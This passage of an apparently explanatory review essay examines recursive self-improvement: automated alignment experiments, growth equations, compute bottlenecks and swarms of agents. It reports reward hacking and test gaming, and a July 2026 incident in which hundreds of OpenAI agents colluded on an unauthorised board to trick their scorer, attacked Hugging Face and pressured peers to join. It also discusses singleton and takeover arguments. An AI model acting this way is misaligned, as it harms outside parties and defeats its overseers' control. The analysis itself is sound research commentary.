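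The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate them. The top-scoring methods also beat the original models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Still, giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

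In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet had helped to train a stronger successor, but only in the last stage of training and only on failures that people had already chosen and learned to measure.

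### Why checkable goals may explain the difference

Claude Opus 4.8 did the main work in both studies, so the model alone cannot explain the difference. The alignment agents learned from a reliable score, soon after each training run, whether an idea had worked, so they could discard bad ideas without having to judge them for themselves. They could also see on a shared leaderboard which approaches to build on. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach, and they made these decisions badly. People had already made the equivalent decisions for the alignment agents by choosing the failures and the benchmarks.

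The wider literature fits this explanation. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that guide self-improvement by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's evaluation of its own work. They observe that the loops with the most reliable signals produce the strongest results.

The alignment agents also had many more attempts, and improving on an original model is easier than writing a paper that a selective conference would accept. Feedback alone was not enough, because the agents in the other study received repeated rejections and carried on. Unlike a rejection, a score shows which of two revisions is better. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give agents the same question with and without a score.

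Even when a goal can be checked, a system can pass the check without achieving the goal. In one robotics loop that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, changes kept passing their tests for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that counted as reaching an object in the test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse problem in research that is hard to supervise, where results may look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

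### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert accepts that AI is now central to AI development, but he expects the trend to be more linear than exponential. In his view, an intelligence explosion requires a loop that is closed, amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency. He calls the real process "lossy self-improvement" because friction undermines all three conditions.

One of his reasons is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at optimising a single measure, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging a model's other abilities. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.

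Lambert thinks the biggest obstacle to rapid improvement is the difficulty of directing thousands of agents at one problem, so he expects diminishing returns from adding more. A researcher benefits greatly from three or four agents, but few people could think of useful work for 300 every day. Copies of similar models also tend to have similar ideas. In the alignment experiments, 98 per cent of the agents' methods for sycophancy relied on the same basic technique, which supports him on this point. A smaller source of friction, he adds, is that company leaders will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute.

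The strongest reply is that friction can slow a self-improvement loop without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose each generation of AI would make research 50 per cent faster, but friction removes two-fifths of the gain. Research still becomes 30 per cent faster with every generation, and those gains compound. Lambert's conclusion requires the losses to grow as AI improves. He argues that they will because models become more complex and harder to improve, but much of the friction he describes comes from people having to supervise agents, think of tasks and supply intuition. An AI that could do these things would remove that friction. Salvaggio reports a November 2026 forecast by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months.

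Some of the experiments weaken Lambert's case, although that forecast is not evidence that the friction will disappear. The alignment agents improved several benchmarks at once while largely preserving general ability, and Claude Sonnet 5 worked on ten failures together. But Sonnet 5's best solution scored seven points below the released model, which fits Lambert's claim that the last part is the hardest. The study by Kirgis and colleagues supports him more directly, because the agents in that study lacked the judgement that he thinks will remain scarce.

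The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI learns to choose good research questions and abandon bad approaches. If it does, most of the human bottlenecks in Lambert's argument will disappear, and chip supply and experiment time will matter more. Otherwise, projects will increasingly wait for human decisions as experiments get faster.

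## Growth equations for automated AI research, 2024–2026

If AI learned to choose good research questions and abandon bad approaches, it could do all the work that human AI researchers do now. Whether progress would then keep speeding up would depend on how quickly further improvements got harder to find. Several recent attempts to settle this start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Unlike Bostrom's equation, it specifies how the difficulty rises, so researchers can try to estimate that rise from data.

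### The standard model

The equation belongs to what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

In models of AI research, *A* usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant representing productivity per researcher.

The exponent λ captures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41 per cent faster, because some of them repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves *A* by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage improvement has halved by the time *A* has quadrupled.

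With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, growth always slows down. AI researchers change this because their number can depend on *A*. If *C* is the amount of compute that runs them, then *L* = *CA*, since a program that becomes twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Solomonoff had made a similar move with cheaper hardware. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

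d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ · *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises with *A*, even with a fixed number of chips, and *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, *A* keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate.

Two notations for this threshold are easy to confuse because both use *r*. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Davidson and his colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β. *The AI explosion might never happen* defines this ratio as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research inputs. Growth accelerates when *r* is above 1 in either notation, but the values usually differ. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, Ord's *r* is 1.1 and Davidson's is 1.25.

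Suppose those are the true values, and *A* initially grows at a rate of 1 a year, which would multiply it by about 2.7 annually if the rate stayed constant. The first doubling takes eight months, and each later one takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. The asymptote is ten years away. If β is 0.6 instead, the exponent is 0.9, each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last, and there is no asymptote. The table shows *A* as a multiple of its original size on each path, with λ = 0.5 throughout.

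| Time elapsed | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 years | 1,024 | 148 | 58 |
| 9 years | 10 billion | 8,100 | 610 |

The three paths are too close after one year to tell apart with current measurements, but by year nine they lead to very different outcomes.

The same exponents affect how far apart two projects end up. If a rival starts with the same *A* but half the leader's compute, and neither learns from the other, the leader is about 4.5 times as efficient after nine years with β = 0.6 and about 400,000 times as efficient with β = 0.4. This is the mathematical basis for the old link between takeoff speed and concentration of power. It depends entirely on the assumption that the projects don't learn from each other, which is not part of Jones's equation.

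The model also simplifies by setting *L* equal to *CA*, which leaves out human researchers, although Davidson and Houlden (2025) have modelled a changing mixture of people and AI. It concerns efficiency, so the amount of AI labour explodes, but the AI need not become any more intelligent. Ord suggests treating the result as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself smarter whenever that was more productive. He acknowledges that the model doesn't cover an actual intelligence explosion.

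### Estimates of the return to research

There is good evidence that β is above zero. Research effort has grown in other industries, including agriculture, as it has for computer chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies that found the same for software and AI algorithms: Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model in 2026 and concluded, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

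An explosion is still possible, because it only requires β to be smaller than λ. Eth and Davidson think that once AI can fully automate AI research, it could plausibly advance faster and faster through software progress alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β without knowing either exponent separately. If research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency eventually settles at λ/β times that rate, where the added effort exactly offsets the added difficulty. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort therefore gives λ/β, the return to research.

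Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the return exactly 1. But they also list other estimates of efficiency growth, which imply very different returns. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that pretraining efficiency tripled each year. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated 3.5-fold yearly growth for the whole process of building a model, and Ho (2026) estimated tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining efficiency had grown 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. Growth in effort is also uncertain. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold.

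The table divides each of these estimates by two possible growth rates of effort, using logarithms because the growth compounds.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return if effort triples each year | Return if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, leading models) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
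| 3.5 times (whole process) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 times (whole process) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The results lie on both sides of the threshold, and choosing among them requires facts that companies have mostly kept private. Researchers know little about how much compute went into training models released since 2024. They know almost nothing about how much companies use to run AI agents for research, and that amount is changing quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold, the calculation needs a new figure for efficiency too. Dividing one growth rate by the other works only when both are steady, and a sudden increase in effort takes time to produce progress.

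### The compute bottleneck

These estimates combine people and compute into a single measure of research effort. Automating research would increase the labour in that total but would not by itself supply more chips for experiments. Experiments already use most of companies' research and development chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took the rest.

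How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the price of compute falls by 1 per cent relative to wages and companies respond by raising their ratio of compute to labour by more than 1 per cent, the elasticity is above 1 and the two inputs are substitutes. If they raise it by less, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

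Suppose a laboratory in which labour and experiments start out equally important gets a hundred times as much labour but no more chips. With an elasticity of 2, its effective research effort rises about thirtyfold, because researchers find ways to manage with fewer experiments. With an elasticity of 1, it rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more researchers could never raise it beyond double.

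Even an elasticity of 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, makes an explosion harder to get. If labour and experiments have equal weight, a rise in labour counts only half as much (in logarithms), so acceleration requires λ/2 to exceed β. In the worked example, λ/2 is 0.25 and β is 0.4, so there is no explosion. Better algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. That could get around the problem, but only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, the number of tests stays limited however efficient the algorithms become.

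Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data they assembled on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' use of labour and compute varied with relative prices, and fitted two versions of the model, which gave conflicting results. Labour and compute are substitutes in one version, which would let automated researchers keep the loop going, and complements in the other, which would stall it. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and add that nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute rises as training runs get larger.

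More data of this kind may not help much, because companies have expanded staff and compute together. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue for experiments in which a company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute to see which shortage held them back. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would be expensive. They suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

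Compute might also limit the loop at the training stage. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency has improved faster for large models, which suggests that some methods help only at large scale. In an extreme case, a company with fixed training compute would soon be unable to improve its models through better algorithms. But companies have kept increasing their training compute, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for other methods and find them.

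The bottleneck would be less serious if AI attracted the money for more chips, as in Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson and colleagues (2026) developed a general condition for networks of such feedback loops. The condition combines the effects of every input on every other into a single number, which must be above 1 for growth to accelerate. A loop through the economy could meet this condition even if the algorithmic loop alone did not, but it would be slower because it requires building chip factories and power stations.

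World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for fully explosive growth at a surprisingly low 13 per cent of tasks automated. It uses a Cobb–Douglas assumption, so tasks that only people can do never become a bottleneck. If they did, each increase in AI labour would add less and less to output, and growth would trail off unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough to compensate.

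### Generation time

Like Solomonoff's equations, the standard model leaves out delay. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord examines how the growth equations change when each round of self-improvement takes time.

He first shows that the link between acceleration and an asymptote depends partly on the form of the equation. In Jones's equation, any growth that stays faster than exponential also reaches infinity at a definite date. But suppose growth follows d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, perhaps because each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of colleagues to learn from grows. *A* would then square at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential but does not reach infinity at any finite date.

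In continuous equations, growth can accelerate without reaching an asymptote only under a narrow range of conditions. When the loop has discrete turns, accelerating growth normally behaves this way. If every turn takes at least a month, a project can complete at most twelve in a year, and twelve finite improvements add up to a finite improvement, however large each one is. An asymptote therefore requires the time per turn to fall towards zero.

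For there to be an asymptote, the time per generation also has to fall fast enough. If successive generations take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the *n*th taking 12/*n*, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. The size of the improvements matters little. Adding the same amount to *A* in every generation would produce an asymptote if the generations shortened quickly enough, while squaring *A* every month would not.

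This is a serious obstacle for language models, since training a leading one takes weeks or months. More efficient algorithms can shorten the time needed to train a model of a given quality, and Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that repeatedly speed up their successors' training. Ord expects these reductions in training time to reach a limit. Scaffold changes are much faster, but he expects them to stop helping if the model stays the same. The slowest loops, such as inventing a successor to today's chip-printing machines, take decades.

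A project can pull far ahead without infinite growth, so Ord's result is less reassuring than it may sound. If each generation takes a month and doubles *A*, *A* grows about 4,000-fold in a year. In the worked example with β = 0.4, the doubling time falls from eight months to three after about fourteen doublings, when *A* has risen nearly 20,000-fold. It reaches one month after thirty doublings, when *A* has risen a billionfold. Minimum generation times of three months or one month would make little difference until around those points, and other limits might well have stopped the process by then. These minimums would matter sooner in a scenario that started faster.

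He thinks an explosion would quite plausibly go through several phases. As AI took over more of the research, the generation time would fall towards machine speed and growth would accelerate. Once the generation time stopped falling, growth would be exponential, at a far higher rate than human researchers had achieved. Finally, *A* would level off as it approached some limit of hardware, algorithms or data. Even without this acceleration, a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of ordinary AI progress every year.

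The choice of *A* also matters. Efficiency could rise enormously without producing abilities that developers do not know how to train, such as good judgement in fields where no program can check the answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Ord observes that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that the model never failed at tasks like those in METR's test. The model might still lack creativity or be slow to learn something new.

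Ord concludes that no finite stretch of data can settle whether growth has an asymptote, because the answer depends on the whole future path of *A*. He still considers evidence that doubling *A* more than doubles the speed of progress a limited reason to expect an explosion. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also includes the length of the development cycle among the quantities worth measuring.

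### How strong the loop is now

The equations so far describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the loop was already strong enough in 2026 to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

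- the return to research, which is λ/β in the standard model;
- the elasticity of research effort with respect to the capability of the AI that assists it;
- the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency.

In the fully automated model, research effort is proportional to *A*, so the product of the last two factors is 1 and only λ/β matters. As long as people and experiments still contribute to research, that product can be much smaller than 1.

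Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 and measured capability with Epoch's public capabilities index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that more efficient algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase in training compute. On past data, doubling either one adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so on these assumptions Anthropic would meet the condition if moving from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

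They then roughly estimated the actual gain. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's technical staff reported in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.6. To reach 1, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

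The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Staff estimated it themselves, and faster staff do not speed up research by the same factor when experiments take as long as before. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, for example, the recent gain would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop was too weak on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but poor evidence of its strength at the end of that period.

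In the same month, Ramez Naam, a technology writer and science-fiction author, reached a more sceptical result in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He concluded that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. He refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply that the loop needs to be less than twice as strong.

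Reasonable changes to the inputs can easily produce a gap this large. Cunningham and colleagues mention an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the fourfold gain applied only to that third, the loop's strength would fall from 0.6 to about 0.2. If the fourfold gain were instead the 1.4- to 2-fold gain that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the strength would be between about 0.14 and 0.28. Either change alone could bring the strength to roughly Naam's range, and both together would put it below 0.1.

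Naam's case also rests on diminishing returns, which he expects to persist even if fully autonomous AI does all the research and coding. In a later essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argued that running more agents in parallel brings rapidly shrinking gains on hard problems, which would mean a low λ in the standard model. He accepts that new data could change the parameters and that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

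Two of the economists who made the original calculation are similarly cautious about it. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), they describe the calibration as "very loose" and intended as a first draft. They considered whether shortages of data, compute and experiments might cause an acceleration to die out, but did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

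A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still greatly speed up progress while companies keep adding staff and chips. If its strength is 0.5, each gain from added staff and chips leads to a further gain half as large, then another a quarter as large, and so on, so the total is eventually twice what the staff and chips would have achieved alone. *Iron Makes Iron* quotes METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. That finding is compatible with a loop well below the threshold for sustaining itself.

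## One mind or many agents, 2025–2026

The growth equations treat AI researchers as a quantity of labour, with one exponent, λ, for duplicated effort. They don't specify whether that labour comes from a single powerful system or from thousands of agents working together. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly imagined a single system. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all work in a Google research team, call this picture "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption" in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay for the journal *Science*. They expect the next intelligence explosion to be plural and social.

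### The argument from earlier explosions

Evans and colleagues argue mainly from history. In their account, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group, while individual brains stayed much the same. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. Their examples include a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

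They think AI continues this sequence, because language models learn from the written record of human society. They expect billions of people to work in constantly changing teams with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a subtask and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same.

This resembles Hanson's 2008 reply to Yudkowsky that humans overtook chimpanzees by passing on what they learned. But people had to rely on groups because nobody could enlarge a human brain or copy its contents. AI developers can both train a larger model and run more copies of an existing one, so human history is weak evidence about which will produce more progress.

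It is even weaker evidence about who will be in control. Evans and colleagues point out that a corporation or state made up of many people can act as a collective agent. They want to keep power divided by having AI systems check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software, and a court's AI might assess an AI that the executive uses. But somebody would have to build these institutions and give them authority. Without them, an explosion could be as social as the essay predicts and still leave one organisation in charge.

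### Voices inside one model

The essay's main evidence about AI comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that shares two authors with the essay. Reasoning models are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. According to the study, these models reason better partly because their chains of thought resemble a discussion among people with different views.

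Kim, Lai and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models, including one built from the same base model as each reasoning model. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four conversational behaviours in the answers: asking and answering a question, switching to another point of view, setting two views against each other, and reconciling them.

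After adjusting for the problem and the length of the text, the researchers found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to include a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to include a change of viewpoint. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. Gemini also estimated how many distinct perspectives each text contained. It found five in one chemistry solution, including a sceptical checker and a specialist in recalling similar reactions.

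To test whether this style of reasoning helped, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 while it played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Amplifying a pattern associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

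They also trained a small model on Countdown by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. Questions and conflicting views became more common in its reasoning even though nothing rewarded them directly. Other copies of the model were first trained on worked examples, written either as dialogues or as monologues. After 40 training steps, the copy trained on dialogues solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles, and the copy trained on monologues solved 28 per cent. The model trained without examples eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained copy.

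These experiments are good evidence that models reason better when they question themselves and change direction, but weaker evidence that conversation itself is the cause. The pattern that doubled accuracy marks surprise or realisation, and amplifying it also made the model check its work much more often. Amplifying a random conversational pattern raised accuracy by only about four points more than amplifying a random non-conversational one. Evans and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. The intervention used one small model and one type of puzzle, and the evidence for the large models is a statistical association.

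The study also does not show that a reasoning model contains several minds. The researchers tested Gemini's ability to tell voices apart on transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed. It identified the right speaker 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent with four. But distinct voices need not come from distinct minds, since a single author can write a play with many voices. The voices in a chain of thought come from one set of weights and have the same text in front of them, so none of them can hide information from the others or run separately. Kim, Lai and colleagues say they do not aim to settle whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. In either case, a single company can own the weights that produce all the voices.

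### General ability from a network

A network of separate agents would be harder for one company to own. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general intelligence might first appear in such a network, without any single agent having it. They call this possibility patchwork AGI. It develops Drexler's idea of many specialised services, but the specialists are agents that can find one another and divide up a task themselves.

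In their example, one agent takes a request for a financial report and asks a second to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts the figures from the filings, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results. The group can produce a report that none of its members could produce alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups to spread because the best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will often prefer a cheaper specialist. Common standards for communication between agents make this easier.

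The patchwork could form gradually, as more skills become available, or suddenly, if somebody introduced a much better program for assigning tasks to agents. In the second case, capability would jump without any one model improving, and people might not notice immediately. To detect it, Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members could solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They also suggest looking for stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

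RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* makes the bolder claim that a distributed superintelligence already exists, because models and agents together can do things that no single model can. This standard is too weak, since a market economy also does things that none of its members can, yet it has no plan and no means of adopting one. Tomašev and colleagues propose a more demanding test, but even a network that passed it would not necessarily act as a single agent.

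The patchwork idea depends on specialists remaining worth using. If one leading model became good enough and cheap enough to do every job in the financial example, the team might consist of four copies of that model with different instructions, all supplied by one developer. Tomašev and colleagues mention that copying helps coordination, since agents from the same base model are less likely to have conflicting aims. Copying also makes it easier for one project to own the entire network.

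### When more agents help

Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the two in 260 combinations of task, model and team structure. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools, the same instructions and a matched computing budget.

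There were four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, one agent assigned the work and reviewed the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discussed the problem with one another. A hybrid team had a leader and some direct discussion between agents. The table shows the average scores of the worst and best teams as percentage differences from a single agent's average score.

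| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis divides easily, because different agents can look into regulation, news and company accounts at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. The messages between them used part of a budget that a single agent could spend on the task.

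Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Better models may therefore make teams unnecessary for work that needs them today, and let teams take on harder work. The study also estimated how much work was lost to uncorrected mistakes. By that measure, independent teams multiplied errors about 17 times, and centralised teams, which have a supervisor, about four times. Failure rates differed much less, at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

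These results apply to teams that share a fixed budget, and apply less to a company that can afford to add a thousand agents and the chips to run them. The study varied the teams' structure and models, but it did not follow a team as it grew from ten agents to ten thousand. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks at larger numbers of agents in software development. Its title comes from a book by Fred Brooks, who observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The paper gives three reasons why earlier studies found limits to adding agents: the agents repeat one another's work, their ideas are too similar, and coordinating them takes more and more effort.

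### Swarms in use

AI companies nevertheless run thousands of agents at once. Anthropic's main internal research platform has about 30,000 running at a time. According to Naam, around 10,000 agents worked concurrently during the 88-hour run in which OpenAI says its system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. These numbers measure how much labour a company can put to work, but not how much the last thousand agents added or how many of the agents were cooperating, since thousands may be busy with unrelated jobs.

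An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows in much more detail how a large group of agents behaves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company's offices and describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

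OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some received impossible tasks by mistake. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Many organised large joint projects to find a way to trick the program that scored their work. About 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

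This organisation, which nobody had designed, developed a division of labour within days. One agent became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to other agents. When Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point worked on something that started with this coordinator. The agents also adopted words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to manage shared equipment. Together they reached several goals that, in the investigators' judgement, even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

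They also had the usual problems of a large organisation. The main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and some disagreements turned into open conflict. The group also depended on a few members. Activity on the attack dropped sharply after the runs of all its identified central coordinators ended, although a lack of useful results also contributed.

### Whether copies form one agent

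A singleton needs only unified control, which states and armies achieve with people who have much less in common than copies of one model do. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* describes a paper by more than 20 people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warn that a single developer could coordinate a workforce of AI agents equivalent to millions of top researchers. If the agents followed instructions, the developer would make the decisions.

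The agents might also act as one without being told to. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they start with the same knowledge and tendencies. The alignment agents' near-uniform methods for reducing sycophancy suggest this. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined the July attack. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they wanted to help their "peers" and expected the results to be useful. This high participation rate gives some support to Bostrom's argument that the parts of an AI may be more united than the members of a government.

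But copies with identical weights can still have different goals. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, each will try to get the better deal. Even the same instruction can put them in competition, because "pass your test" refers to a different test for each copy. Their knowledge also diverges as they work. Kim, Gu and colleagues cite a finding that agents' views of their environment overlapped by only 34 per cent after ten interactions.

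The most striking sign of unity in July was that some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Other agents had to persuade them. These recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and occasionally put heavy pressure on them. One recruiter argued that the other agent could no longer earn a score and so had nothing to lose. Such sacrifices show less devotion to the group than they first seem to. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

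The incident also shows that a company can own a swarm of agents without controlling it. OpenAI ran all the agents on its own systems, yet hundreds of them worked together for several days on something it had not authorised. The fifth step of the singleton argument requires that whoever holds the advantage can use it, and a company could not count on doing so with agents like these. The agents were not in a position to use it either, because their alliance lasted only days and they were mostly trying to pass a test.

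Thousands of businesses may run agents from the same developer, so capability can look widely distributed while depending on copies of one model. If those copies favoured one another over the businesses they worked for, separate ownership would provide less protection than it seems to. The agents in July helped others that had different tasks, even though at least two OpenAI models were involved. But they had similar problems and little reason to compete. It would take much stronger evidence to show that agents would cooperate against customers whose interests conflicted.

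### What swarms mean for speed

Once a company has trained a model, it needs only more compute to run additional copies, so the supply of AI labour can grow very quickly. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian article about an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, reports a cautious estimate that the number of available agents could grow more than a thousandfold by 2030. The essay lists collectives of agents and recursive self-improvement as separate routes to superintelligence. Collectives would speed up recursive self-improvement if their agents worked on AI research, but only to the extent that the agents could do that research in parallel.

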